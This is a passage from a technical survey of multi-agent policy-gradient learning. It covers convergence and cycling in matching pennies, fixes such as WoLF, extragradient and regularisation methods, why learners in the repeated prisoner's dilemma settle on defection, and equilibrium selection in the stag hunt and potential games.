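When the learners circle the equilibrium, their average payoffs equal their equilibrium payoffs. Each player's expected payoff is a constant, the equilibrium payoff, plus multiples of $a$, $b$ and $ab$. Along an ellipse $a$ varies like a cosine and $b$ like a sine, so $a$, $b$ and $ab$ all average to zero over a full turn, leaving only the constant. In matching pennies the row player's payoff is $4ab$. On a circle of radius $\rho$ it swings between $-2\rho^2$ and $2\rho^2$ twice per turn, with an average of zero.

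A path that reaches an edge of the square slides along it until it can follow an ellipse that fits inside. In matching pennies, that ellipse is the circle of radius 1/2, and the payoff along it varies between −1/2 and 1/2.

The result also holds for finite steps that shrink at a suitable rate, such as $\eta_k=k^{-2/3}$ at step $k$. The drift formula suggests why. The squares of these steps have a finite sum, so the outward drift dies away, but the steps have an infinite sum, so the pair never stops circling.

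Bowling (2003), in *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations*, calls this notion of convergence rather weak. A player's expected payoff can be arbitrarily poor at any moment, provided that good periods make up for it. Bowling also warns about games with several states, where a learner may use the estimated value of the next state to judge its latest action. If that value is cycling, the credit for a good decision can arrive after the value has fallen again.

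The theorem doesn't cover games with more actions, games with states, or policies that depend on earlier rounds. With three actions, learners may not even circle an equilibrium. *Convergence and No-Regret in Multiagent Learning* (Bowling) reports that gradient learners never settle in Shapley's game, a general-sum game with three actions per player, yet each earns more on average than any fixed strategy would have earned against the same play. Policies that depend on earlier rounds have more parameters, so a pair of them is no longer a point in a square. The next section shows how much difference this makes in the prisoner's dilemma.

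### Learning faster when losing

In *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, Bowling and Veloso (2002) proposed a remedy called WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast"). Each player uses a small learning rate $\ell_{\min}$ when winning and a larger one, $\ell_{\max}$, when losing. A player counts as winning if its current policy earns more against the co-player's current policy than its equilibrium policy would.

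In the circling case, the row player's policy $x$ earns $(x-x^*)\,g_{\text{row}}(y)$ more than its equilibrium policy $x^*$ would. This product is positive exactly when $x is moving away from $x^*$, so under this rule the player takes small steps away from $x^*$ and large steps back toward it.

At any moment in the cycle one player is moving out and the other is moving in. Each quarter turn follows a piece of an ellipse that is narrower in the direction the pair is heading, and it shrinks the distance from the equilibrium by the factor $\sqrt{\ell_{\min}/\ell_{\max}}$. A full turn shrinks it by

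$$\left(\frac{\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}}\right)^2.$$

If the learning rate when losing is twice the rate when winning, each turn around the equilibrium reduces the distance to it by 75%. Bowling proves that with infinitely small steps, the policies themselves converge to a Nash equilibrium in every two-player, two-action game. This holds even if only one player uses WoLF and the other follows its plain gradient. Finite steps still add some outward drift, but at a step size of 0.01 it is 13% per turn, which is small compared with the 75% reduction.

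The definition of winning matters in general-sum games. In Bowling's example, the row player's first action earns 0 if the co-player plays its first action and 3 if the co-player plays its second. The row player's second action earns 1 and 2 in the same cases. Both players mix equally at the equilibrium, where the row player earns 1.5. Suppose the row player now plays its first action with probability 0.1 and the co-player plays its first with probability 0.9. The row player earns only 1.02, but its equilibrium policy would earn just 0.7 against this co-player. By the WoLF rule it is winning, so it moves away from the equilibrium slowly. Under a rule that compared 1.02 with 1.5, it would count as losing and move away quickly, which works against convergence.

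To use this form of WoLF, an independent learner would have to know its own payoff table, the co-player's current probabilities and an equilibrium. Bowling's later algorithm, GIGA-WoLF, replaces the equilibrium with a second copy of the player's own policy that learns at a third of the speed. After each gradient step, the algorithm pulls the main policy towards the slow copy. The main policy moves further when the slow copy is doing better, which again amounts to learning fast when losing.

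Bowling's convergence proof for GIGA-WoLF covers only two-action games against a co-player that uses plain gradient ascent. In experiments with estimated gradients, two GIGA-WoLF players converged in rock-paper-scissors, where plain gradient learners did not, but failed to converge in Shapley's game.

### One slow learner and one fast learner

In *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich study REINFORCE itself in zero-sum Markov games where each player sees only the state, its own actions and its own rewards. They prove that the method works if one player learns much more slowly than the other. The fast player then stays close to a best response, so the slow player is in effect improving a single function, its return against a best response.

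Matching pennies shows what this rule does and doesn't achieve. If the row player has learning rate $\eta_s$ and the co-player a larger rate $\eta_f$, the circle becomes an ellipse. The co-player's probability can stray at most 1/2 from the equilibrium, so in the long run the row player's strays at most

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\eta_s/\eta_f}.$$

When one player's learning rate is 100 times the other's, the slow player's probability of playing heads stays within 0.05 of one half, while the fast player's may keep moving across its whole range. The players still circle the equilibrium, but only the fast one moves far from it.

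The theorem guarantees that the slow player's policies are, on average over training, nearly optimal against a best-responding co-player. It gives no guarantee for the fast player's policies, so getting both players' equilibrium policies would require a second training run with the roles exchanged.

The learning rates in the proof are also tiny. For an error of $\epsilon$, the slow rate is proportional to $\epsilon^{10.5}$ and the fast one to $\epsilon^6$, so halving the error means cutting the slow rate by a factor of more than 1,400. Daskalakis and colleagues say they did not try to optimise these numbers. A more basic limitation is that the players must agree beforehand on who will be slow, which requires a small amount of coordination between supposedly independent learners.

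"Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning" calls its two-timescale rule, which gives the players unequal learning rates, necessary because players using plain gradient updates with equal rates can circle at a constant distance from equilibrium even in one-shot games. Other kinds of update can stop the circling even when the rates are equal.

### Looking ahead and pulling back

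The extragradient method has both players take a trial step, measure their gradients at the trial point, and then apply those gradients from where they started. In matching pennies the trial point is a little further round the circle, so the gradient there points slightly inward. The squared distance from the equilibrium changes by the factor

$$(1-16\eta^2)^2+16\eta^2=1-16\eta^2+256\eta^4.$$

With a step size of 0.1, each update now moves the pair about 7% closer to the equilibrium, whereas plain gradient ascent moved it 7.7% further away.

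Optimistic gradient methods get nearly the same effect without the trial step. They count the latest gradient twice and subtract the one before it, which extrapolates the co-player's recent movement. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) says that both methods make the actual policies converge in zero-sum games.

Regularisation instead penalises nearly deterministic policies. A simple version subtracts $\tfrac{\tau}{2}a^2$ from the row player's payoff and $\tfrac{\tau}{2}b^2$ from the co-player's. Each update then multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $(1-\eta\tau)^2+16\eta^2$. With $\tau=1$ and a step size of 0.1, this factor is 0.97, so the pair spirals inward.

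Here the penalty pulls the policies towards one half, which happens to be the equilibrium. In most games the penalty shifts the point where the learners settle, so it has to fade during training. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, note that convergence is slower when the penalty fades slowly enough to keep the policies converging throughout training.

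### From average policies to the policies in play

Older guarantees for zero-sum games concern the average of all the policies a player has used. The duality gap, the usual measure of distance from equilibrium, adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response. In matching pennies it equals $2|a|+2|b|$. For two learners on the circle of radius 1/2, the gap of their current policies stays between 1 and 1.41, even though the gap of their average policies tends to zero.

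A player's regret is how much more its best fixed policy would have earned against the co-player's past play than the player actually earned. When we add the two players' average regrets in a one-shot zero-sum game, the earned payoffs cancel, leaving exactly the duality gap of the average policies. Any two learners whose average regret vanishes therefore have average policies that approach equilibrium. This argument fails in a general-sum game because the earned payoffs don't cancel.

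Averaging has practical limits too. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) points out that it isn't clear how to average policies represented by neural networks. In Markov games, the average may not be a good policy, because a player's return is not linear in its action probabilities when those probabilities affect which states come next.

Researchers have therefore turned to last-iterate convergence, where the policies actually in play approach equilibrium. Progress was fast from 2025 to 2026. How quickly the policies can converge depends strongly on what the players can observe. In the table, $t$ is the number of rounds, and the rates omit logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the game.

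| Zero-sum game | Each player observes | Duality gap of current policies | Rounds needed to halve it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | Expected payoff of every action | $t^{-1}$ | 2 times as many | Cai and colleagues |
| One-shot | Own payoff and co-player's action | $t^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as many | Hait and colleagues |
| One-shot | Own payoff | $t^{-1/4}$ | 16 times as many | Fiegel and colleagues |
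| Markov | Own payoff and the state | $t^{-1/4}$ | 16 times as many | Zhang |

REINFORCE learners normally see only their own payoffs. For such learners, last-iterate convergence is provably slower than convergence of the average policies, which can reach a rate of $t^{-1/2}$. Fiegel and colleagues explain the difference with a family of games similar to matching pennies. One player's equilibrium policy depends on a small unknown number $\varepsilon$ in the payoffs, while the co-player's equilibrium policy is always to play each action with probability one half. When the co-player's probability is at distance $\delta$ from one half, $\varepsilon$ changes the first player's expected payoff by $2\delta\varepsilon$, so at exactly one half it has no visible effect.

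The first player can therefore learn its equilibrium policy only while the co-player is away from its own equilibrium policy. If $\delta$ shrinks like $t^{-1/4}$, the evidence about $\varepsilon$ grows like $\varepsilon^2\sqrt t$, enough to detect $\varepsilon$ down to about $t^{-1/4}$. If $\delta$ shrinks faster, the first player learns more slowly. This is why no method can guarantee a rate better than $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability.

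In *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) reach this limit with a regulariser that grows without bound as any action's probability approaches zero. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...*, Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) show that players who also see each other's actions can recover the $t^{-1/2}$ rate, because they can estimate the payoff table entry by entry.

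The newest result, in Zhang's *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026), extends the $t^{-1/4}$ rate to Markov games. Both players follow the same rule, so they don't need to agree on which of them learns slowly. Each player divides a payoff signal by the probability of the action it took, which is the REINFORCE estimate for a learner whose parameters are its action probabilities. The signal comes from a learned value estimate instead of the full return. That estimate changes by a small, capped amount, and only after play has visited every state, so the policies have time to adapt. The best previous rate that held throughout training was slightly worse than $t^{-1/9}$. At that rate, halving the gap requires multiplying the number of rounds by more than 500.

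Zhang's theorem requires play to reach every state from every other in bounded expected time, whatever policies the players use. The investment game from the previous section fails this condition because play stays in the low state forever if nobody invests.

### Why the proofs need zero-sum games

In matching pennies, the joint update is always at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the learners' current strategies, so even a small inward correction makes the learners converge. One-shot zero-sum games with more actions have a similar property, called monotonicity, which ensures that the joint update never points away from an equilibrium.

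This guarantee does not extend to general-sum games. If both players receive 1 for matching and −1 for differing, then $u=u'=4$, and learners who start slightly above one half with $x=y$ move straight away from the mixed equilibrium. The extragradient method moves them away faster, multiplying their distance from the equilibrium by 1.56 per update at a step size of 0.1. These learners still reach a corner where both always match, but larger games may have no such corner where learners can settle.

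Two-action games are a special case because learners circle only when the game has a zero-sum structure. Circling requires $uu'<0$, and we can then turn the game into a zero-sum game by rescaling one player's payoffs and dropping the terms that player cannot influence. WoLF's success in every two-action game is therefore weak evidence that it would succeed in general-sum games with more actions.

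Even zero-sum Markov games can lack monotonicity, as Daskalakis and colleagues show with a single-state game that may end after any round. Proofs for zero-sum Markov games rely instead on all equilibria of a zero-sum game having the same value. Each state then has one correct value for the learners to estimate, and their choice of action there becomes a one-shot zero-sum game. In a general-sum game, the value of a later state can depend on which equilibrium the players will reach there.

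Ma (2026) notes in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* that computing even an approximate Nash equilibrium is intractable in general with more than two players. Ma proves last-iterate convergence for fixed-length games in which rewards come from pairwise interactions and sum to zero across all players. The players must know the full model of the game and see one another's policies, so the result doesn't apply to REINFORCE learners.

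Some of these methods also work beyond zero-sum games. In *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022) prove that an optimistic policy-gradient method finds equilibria in both two-player zero-sum Markov games and Markov games where all players share one reward, even when the players don't know which kind they are in. The guarantee doesn't cover mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly align and partly conflict.

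## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: why learners settle on defection when cooperation is also stable

Unlike in matching pennies, independent learners easily reach an equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They nearly always end up in the one where both defect, even though the game also has cooperative equilibria.

In the repeated game, a player's action can affect what its co-player does later in the same episode. If the co-player tends to return cooperation, cooperating lowers the player's reward by 1 in the current round and may add 2 in the next. Independent REINFORCE can account for this effect without a model of the co-player, because an action's reward-to-go includes the rewards of all later rounds. However, REINFORCE still doesn't account for the action's effect on what the co-player learns between episodes.

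### Strategies with a memory of one round

In a memory-one strategy, a player's action depends only on the previous round. The strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the table, C stands for cooperation and D for defection, and the player's own action comes first.

| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
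|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat copies the co-player's last action. Grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, then defects forever. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last action if the co-player cooperated and switches if the co-player defected.

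Memory-one strategies are a small subset of the possible strategies, since a strategy may depend on the whole history of play. Foerster and colleagues justify considering only memory-one strategies by citing Press and Dyson's proof that a player with a good one can effectively force the game to be played as if both players had a memory of one round.

### Why repetition creates many equilibria

Suppose both players use grim trigger and discount each further round by a factor $\gamma$. If both keep cooperating, each gets $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$. A player that defects gets 2 in that round and at most 0 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if $1/(1-\gamma)\ge 2$, which means $\gamma\ge 1/2$. With a general cost $c$ and benefit $b$, the condition is $\gamma\ge c/b$.

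The threat of permanent defection can support many other patterns of play. Suppose two players agree to repeat a ten-round cycle in which both cooperate for nine rounds and player 1 defects alone in the tenth. Player 1 then averages 1.1 per round and player 2 averages 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.96, keeping to the schedule is always worth at least 19 to either player, while breaking it yields at most 2. Players who can track their place in the cycle and who answer any breach with permanent defection are therefore in equilibrium. The same argument works if player 1 defects alone every eleventh or every twelfth round.

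By the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, almost any possible pair of average payoffs can result from a Nash equilibrium, provided each player gets more than it can secure on its own. In this game a player can secure 0 by always defecting. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* applies the theorem to the prisoner's dilemma used here, also known as the donation game, and concludes that an equilibrium can sustain mutual cooperation.

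Wolfe and Plotkin point out that the theorem doesn't determine which of these equilibria the players will reach. Meulemans and colleagues call the cooperative ones notoriously hard to reach through self-interested reward maximisation. We can see why from the gradient.

### When the gradient favours cooperation

The calculation is simplest for reactive strategies, which depend only on the co-player's last action. A reactive strategy cooperates with probability $p$ after the co-player cooperated and with probability $q$ after the co-player defected. *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* treats these strategies as the points $(p,q)$ of a unit square. Always defect is the corner $(0,0)$, always cooperate is $(1,1)$ and tit-for-tat is $(1,0)$. The last corner, $(0,1)$, is a reversed tit-for-tat that cooperates only after a defection. Grim trigger isn't in the square because it also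 depends on the player's own last action.

The difference $r=p-q$ is the player's reciprocity. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for always cooperate and for always defect, because their moves don't depend on the opponent's.

Take the average payoff per round in a very long game, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the fractions of rounds in which the two players cooperate. Player 2 cooperates with probability $q_2$ after a defection and with probability $q_2+r_2$ after cooperation. The same holds for player 1, so

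$$x_1=q_1+r_1x_2,\qquad x_2=q_2+r_2x_1.$$

Player 1's payoff is $b x_2-c x_1$. Substituting for $x_2$ gives

$$\pi_1=b\,q_2+(b\,r_2-c)\,x_1.$$

Against a reactive co-player, then, the only thing that matters about player 1's strategy is how often it cooperates. Each extra unit of cooperation costs $c$ and brings back $b r_2$. If we differentiate the two equations for $x_1$ and $x_2$, we get the gradient, which Wolfe and Plotkin derive in an equivalent form:

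$$\frac{\partial\pi_1}{\partial p_1}=(b\,r_2-c)\,\frac{x_2}{1-r_1r_2},\qquad \frac{\partial\pi_1}{\partial q_1}=(b\,r_2-c)\,\frac{1-x_2}{1-r_1r_2}.$$

The fractions are positive as long as both players sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect. The factor $x_2$ appears because player 1 uses $p_1$ only after player 2 has cooperated, and $1-x_2$ appears because player 1 uses $q_1$ only after player 2 has defected. The denominator accounts for feedback, since extra cooperation by player 1 changes what player 2 does, which changes what player 1 does next.

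Both components therefore have the sign of $b r_2-c$. Player 1 learns to cooperate more if its co-player's reciprocity is above $c/b$, which is 1/2 with the payoffs used here, and less if it is below. Using logit parameters multiplies each component by a positive number, so the signs stay the same. Because the co-player's reply arrives one round later, discounting changes the factor to $\gamma b r_2-c$, which raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.52 when $\gamma=0.96$.

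Two co-players show the difference. Player 1 starts out cooperating half the time whatever happens, with $p_1=q_1=0.5$.

- **Reciprocity 0.8.** The co-player has $p_2=0.9$ and $q_2=0.1$, so $b r_2-c=0.6$. Both components of player 1's gradient are $+0.3$. If player 1 raises both of its probabilities to 0.6, the co-player's cooperation rises from 50% to 58%, and player 1's payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.56.
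- **Reciprocity 0.2.** The co-player has $p_2=0.6$ and $q_2=0.4$, so $b r_2-c=-0.6$. Both components are $-0.3$. The same change by player 1 raises the co-player's cooperation only to 52%, and player 1's payoff falls to 0.44.

At the start, both co-players cooperate in half the rounds, and player 1 earns 0.50 against either. They differ in how strongly their behaviour depends on player 1's actions. A co-player that always cooperates has a reciprocity of 0 and encourages defection just as strongly as one that always defects.

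High reciprocity is rare at the start of training. The strategies with $p-q>1/2$ form a triangle in the corner of the square next to tit-for-tat. Its two short sides are 1/2 long, so its area is 1/8. If a co-player's $p$ and $q$ are independent and uniformly random, the co-player therefore rewards cooperation with probability 1/8, and two such players both reward it with probability 1/64. Wolfe and Plotkin also averaged the gradient over all co-players in the square and found that both components were negative for every strategy the learner might have.

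### Two learners, update by update

When both players learn, each one's reciprocity changes too. Subtracting the two components of the gradient shows that player 1's reciprocity changes at the rate

$$(b\,r_2-c)\,\frac{2x_2-1}{1-r_1r_2}.$$

When a player is learning to cooperate less and its co-player cooperates in more than half the rounds, $p$ therefore falls faster than $q$, and reciprocity falls. If the co-player mostly defects, $q$ falls faster than $p$, and reciprocity rises.

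Suppose player 1 starts with $p=0.9$ and $q=0.3$, and player 2 with $p=0.8$ and $q=0.6$. Each player cooperates in 75% of rounds. They adjust their probabilities directly, using exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.2. Any probability that would fall below 0 is set to 0.

| Updates | Player 1's reciprocity | Player 2's reciprocity | Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
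| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 59% | 75% |
| 6 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 25% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 4% | 17% |
| 17 | −0.04 | 0.47 | 33% | 15% |
| 23 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0% | 0% |

At first player 2 gains from cooperating but player 1 does not, because player 2 forgives most defections. Player 1 therefore cooperates less. Since player 2 usually cooperates, this mainly lowers player 1's $p$, which reduces its reciprocity. After two updates, player 1's reciprocity is below one half, so player 2 no longer gains from cooperating either, and from then on both cooperate less.

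Cooperation then recovers briefly. By the sixth update player 1 mostly defects, so player 2 mainly lowers its $q$, from 0.50 to 0.14 over the next four updates, while its $p$ stays near 0.7. This makes player 2 more reciprocal, and by the tenth update player 1 has a reason to cooperate again. But player 2 now defects in five rounds out of six, so player 1 learns mainly to cooperate after defections. Player 1's $q$ rises from 0 to 0.33 and its reciprocity falls to about zero. Player 2 can now exploit player 1, and lowers its own $p$ from 0.70 to 0.47, which again removes player 1's reason to cooperate.

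After 23 updates both players have $q=0$, and any cooperation in the opening rounds soon stops. Their values of $p$, 0.27 and 0.21, stop changing because neither player encounters cooperation again. In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, where every probability stays a little above 0 and a little below 1, occasional accidental cooperation would keep the gradient nonzero and push $p$ down as well.

Learners with identical strategies and learning rates don't recover this way. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that if their shared reciprocity starts below $c/b$, it stays below, and neither $p$ nor $q$ ever rises. The proof requires a learning rate of at most $(1-c/b)^2/b$, which is 1/8 here.

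Even learners that already cooperate can stop cooperating this way. The model has a cooperative resting point called generous tit-for-tat, which nearly always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Its reciprocity equals $c/b$, so a co-player earns the same whatever it does and has no gradient to follow. If identical learners become slightly more forgiving, their reciprocity falls below $c/b$ and they cannot return to the resting point. In a simulation with 250 such learners, adding one millionth to everyone's $q$ destroyed cooperation.

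Two learners still converged to mutual defection when Wolfe and Plotkin added small random disturbances to their updates. Larger populations can behave differently, especially if their members learn at unequal rates, as a later section explains.

### Experiments with independent learners

Foerster and colleagues tested independent policy-gradient learners in this game. Each agent had a memory-one policy with five adjustable probabilities, and the discount factor was 0.96. They trained pairs of these learners 50 times from random starting policies using exact gradients, then did the same using policy gradients estimated from batches of 4,000 sampled episodes and a learned critic. Mutual cooperation earned each agent −1 per round, and mutual defection earned −2.

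The independent learners ended with an average reward of −1.98 in both versions, which is equivalent to 0.02 with the payoffs used here, where full cooperation would earn 1. With exact gradients, nearly all agents learned to defect whatever happened in the previous round. Sampling noise cannot be the cause of this defection, because exact gradients have none.

The standard deviation across runs was 0.14 with exact gradients and 0.00 with sampled ones. Exact-gradient learners may have reached cooperation once, since one fully cooperative run among 50 would produce their mean of −1.98 and standard deviation of 0.14. A single success would be consistent with how few starting points favour cooperation.

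The result agrees with earlier work, such as a 1996 study by Sandholm and Crites of learners that estimate action values instead of following a policy gradient. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) later repeated the exact-gradient experiment with the original payoffs to check their own code, and their independent learners also averaged −1.98.

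Other repeated games have the same problem. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) studied competition between learning rules, in which the more successful rules spread. They found that selfish learning is unstable in most of the classical two-player repeated games, so other learning rules would eventually displace it.

### Strict equilibria attract REINFORCE learners

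A theorem by Giannou and colleagues shows that policy gradient can settle at cooperative equilibria, so instability is not a general explanation for why learners settle on defection.

It concerns strict equilibria. In a game with states, the policies must be deterministic and the loss from deviating must show up in the gradient: any small move away from the equilibrium policy, in any state, has to lower the player's return at first order. Near such an equilibrium $\pi^*$, the joint update field $F$ satisfies

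$$\langle F(\pi),\,\pi-\pi^*\rangle\le-\mu\,\|\pi-\pi^*\|$$

for some $\mu>0$. The left side is negative when the players' joint update points towards the equilibrium. The inequality says that the pull towards the equilibrium has a strength of at least $\mu$ and does not fade as the learners get closer. In matching pennies, by contrast, the update was always at right angles to this direction.

Giannou and colleagues prove that learners who start close enough to a strict equilibrium converge to it with probability at least $1-\delta$. The chance of failure $\delta$ can be as small as we like, if the steps are small enough. The proof covers REINFORCE, with every player using only its own rewards, under these conditions:

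- The game has finitely many states and actions. After every round it ends with some positive probability, which plays the same role as discounting.
- Play reaches every state with positive probability, whatever policies the players use.
- The parameters are the action probabilities themselves. After each step, the algorithm moves them back to the nearest valid probabilities.
- The learning rate at episode $n$ shrinks like $n^{-a}$, with $a$ above 2/3 and at most 1. The players also mix in random exploration that fades at a suitable rate.

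With a learning rate proportional to $1/n$ and exploration proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, the expected squared distance from the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, provided the learners stay near it and the constant in the learning rate is large enough. The distance itself then shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many episodes.

A small change to the algorithm makes convergence much faster. A learner can keep a running total of its gradient steps and convert that total into valid probabilities only when it has to act, instead of correcting the probabilities after each step and continuing from there. The steady pull then drives the total so far outside the valid region that a single noisy estimate no longer changes the policy, so the learned policies reach the equilibrium exactly after a finite number of updates.

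The finite number may be very large, though. A discount factor of 0.96 corresponds to a 0.04 chance of the game ending after each round. For two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the paper's bound on the variance of the REINFORCE estimate is then almost 19 million divided by the smallest action probability.

The guarantee is local because a game may have several strict equilibria, or cycles that also attract learners, and the outcome depends on where the learners start. It holds with high probability rather than certainty because a run of misleading estimates can always move learners away from the equilibrium, however close they start. Giannou and colleagues leave softmax policies and neural networks to future work, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the learners of Foerster and colleagues.

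### Which strategies are strict

To apply the theorem to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, we need play to visit all four outcomes of the previous round, which it won't if every game starts from scratch. Two players who always defect would never see a round of mutual cooperation, so either could change its response to that outcome without losing anything, and always defect would not be a strict equilibrium. One remedy is to start each episode as if one of the four outcomes had just occurred, with each having a positive probability.

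Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, tested every deterministic memory-one strategy. Such a strategy either cooperates or defects after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, so there are 16. For each one, they supposed that both players use it and checked whether its choice was strictly better than the alternative after every outcome. Only three strategies pass for a range of discount factors.

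**Always defect** passes for every discount factor. The co-player will defect in any case, so cooperating costs 1 and brings nothing back.

**Grim trigger** passes if $\gamma>c/b$, which is 1/2 here. Under that condition, cooperating is strictly better after mutual cooperation, by the calculation above. After any other outcome, the co-player will defect forever, so defecting is strictly better.

**Win-stay, lose-shift** passes if $\gamma>c/(b-c)$. With $b=2$ and $c=1$, it would need a discount factor above 1, so it never passes. With $b=3$ and $c=1$, it would pass for any discount factor above 1/2.

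Tit-for-tat is not a best response to itself after some outcomes, although it is often given as the standard example of a cooperative equilibrium. Suppose that player 1 has just defected and player 2 has just cooperated. If both now play tit-for-tat, they swap roles in every round, and player 1 earns −1, 2, −1, 2 and so on, which is worth about 11.7 with a discount factor of 0.96. If player 1 instead cooperates from now on, it earns −1 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 23.

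Foerster and colleagues count tit-for-tat as an equilibrium because their games begin without a previous round, so two tit-for-tat players never see a defection. But the equilibrium is not strict, because always cooperating gets exactly the same return against tit-for-tat. A learner can therefore drift from tit-for-tat to always cooperating without lowering its return, losing the reciprocity that kept its co-player cooperating.

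Grim trigger is thus a cooperative strategy that attracts REINFORCE learners, just as always defect does. When episodes can start from any outcome, two grim players cooperate only if the episode starts from mutual cooperation. But if each of the other three starts has a probability of only 1%, the pair cooperates throughout 97% of episodes.

Since both strategies are locally stable, stability cannot explain why learners end up defecting. What matters is where they start. A simple family of strategies shows how close to grim trigger they need to be. Suppose both players cooperate with probability $g$ after mutual cooperation and always defect otherwise, so that $g=1$ is grim trigger and $g=0$ is always defect. After mutual cooperation, the discounted return of each player is

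$$V=\frac{(b-c)\,g}{1-\gamma g^2}.$$

Cooperating once more costs $c$. With probability $g$ the co-player cooperates as well, and the pair then starts the next round from mutual cooperation, which is worth $\gamma V$. Cooperating is better than defecting if $\gamma gV>c$, which simplifies to

$$g^2>\frac{c}{\gamma b}.$$

With the payoffs used here and a discount factor of 0.96, $g$ must exceed 0.72. Two learners who start at 0.75 move towards grim trigger, while two who start at 0.70 move towards always defect. $g$ is squared because cooperation continues only if both players cooperate, so each player's chance of defecting weakens the other's incentive to cooperate.

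Making the players more patient barely helps. The threshold falls only to 0.71 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, even though grim trigger is strict for any $\gamma$ above 0.5. A larger benefit helps much more. With $b=10$ and $\gamma=0.96$, the threshold is 0.32.

Learners who start with all their probabilities at one half are in a worse position than this family suggests. They don't react to each other, so after every outcome cooperating is worse than defecting by the full cost $c$, however large the benefit and however patient the players.

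## Stag hunt and team games: convergence, poor equilibria and noise

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where learners end up depends on where they start. The same is true in the stag hunt, even with a single round and no memory or threats. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Co-player hunts stag | Co-player hunts hare |
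|---|---|---|
| **Player hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Player hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The stag hunt has two strict equilibria, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Both players prefer the first, so a player has reason to hunt hare only when unsure that the other will hunt stag.

### Most learners end up with hare

Let $x$ and $y$ be the players' probabilities of hunting stag. The interaction coefficient is 4 for both players, and the advantage gap of stag over hare is

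$$g(y)=4y-3.$$

Hunting stag pays only if the co-player does so more than three quarters of the time.

Suppose both players adjust their probabilities directly, in small steps of equal size. Write $a=x-3/4$ and $b=y-3/4$. Inside the square of possible policies, $a$ changes at the rate $4b$ and $b$ at the rate $4a$, so the sum $a+b$ keeps its sign and grows exponentially in size, while the difference $a-b$ shrinks. The pair therefore ends up hunting stag if $x+y$ starts above 1.5 and hare if it starts below. The starting points that lead to stag form a right triangle with legs of length 1/2, which covers one eighth of the square.

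A player's probability of hunting stag can change direction during learning. If one player starts at 0.9 and the other at 0.65, the first player's probability initially falls, because 0.65 is below the threshold. But the second player's probability rises faster than the first's falls, and both end up hunting stag. If the first player starts at 0.8 instead, both end up hunting hare. If both start at 0.5, they move toward hare without changing direction.

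The one-eighth share depends on the learning rule. If one player learns four times as fast as the other, the slow learner's distance from 3/4 counts twice as much as the fast learner's, and the share of starting points that lead to stag rises to 14%. For softmax learners with one logit each, it is about 20%. Changing the payoffs can have a larger effect. If a lone stag hunter loses 6 instead of getting 0, the gap becomes $10y-9$, and the share for equal learners who adjust their probabilities directly falls to 2%, although the payoffs at both equilibria are unchanged.

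### Potential games

Both off-diagonal entries of the stag hunt's Jacobian are 4, so it is symmetric, and the joint update field is the gradient of

$$\phi(x,y)=4xy-3x-3y.$$

Learners who climb this function in small steps cannot circle as they do in matching pennies.

By the usual definition, a one-shot game is a potential game if there is a function of the players' policies, called the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its policy. The prisoner's dilemma from the earlier section is one, and so is every game in which all players receive the same reward.

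Traffic is a standard example with conflicting interests. Each driver picks a road, and the cost of road $e$ to each driver on it is $c_e(k)$ when $k$ drivers use it. Each road's total is $c_e(1)+c_e(2)+\dots+c_e(k)$, and the grand total is the sum of these over all roads. When a driver switches roads, the old road's total loses its last term and the new road's total gains one. The grand total therefore changes by exactly as much as the driver's own cost.

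Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extend the definition to games with states. A Markov potential game has a function $\Phi_s$ of all the policies such that, for every player $i$, every state $s$ and every pair of policies $\pi^i$ and $\tilde\pi^i$,

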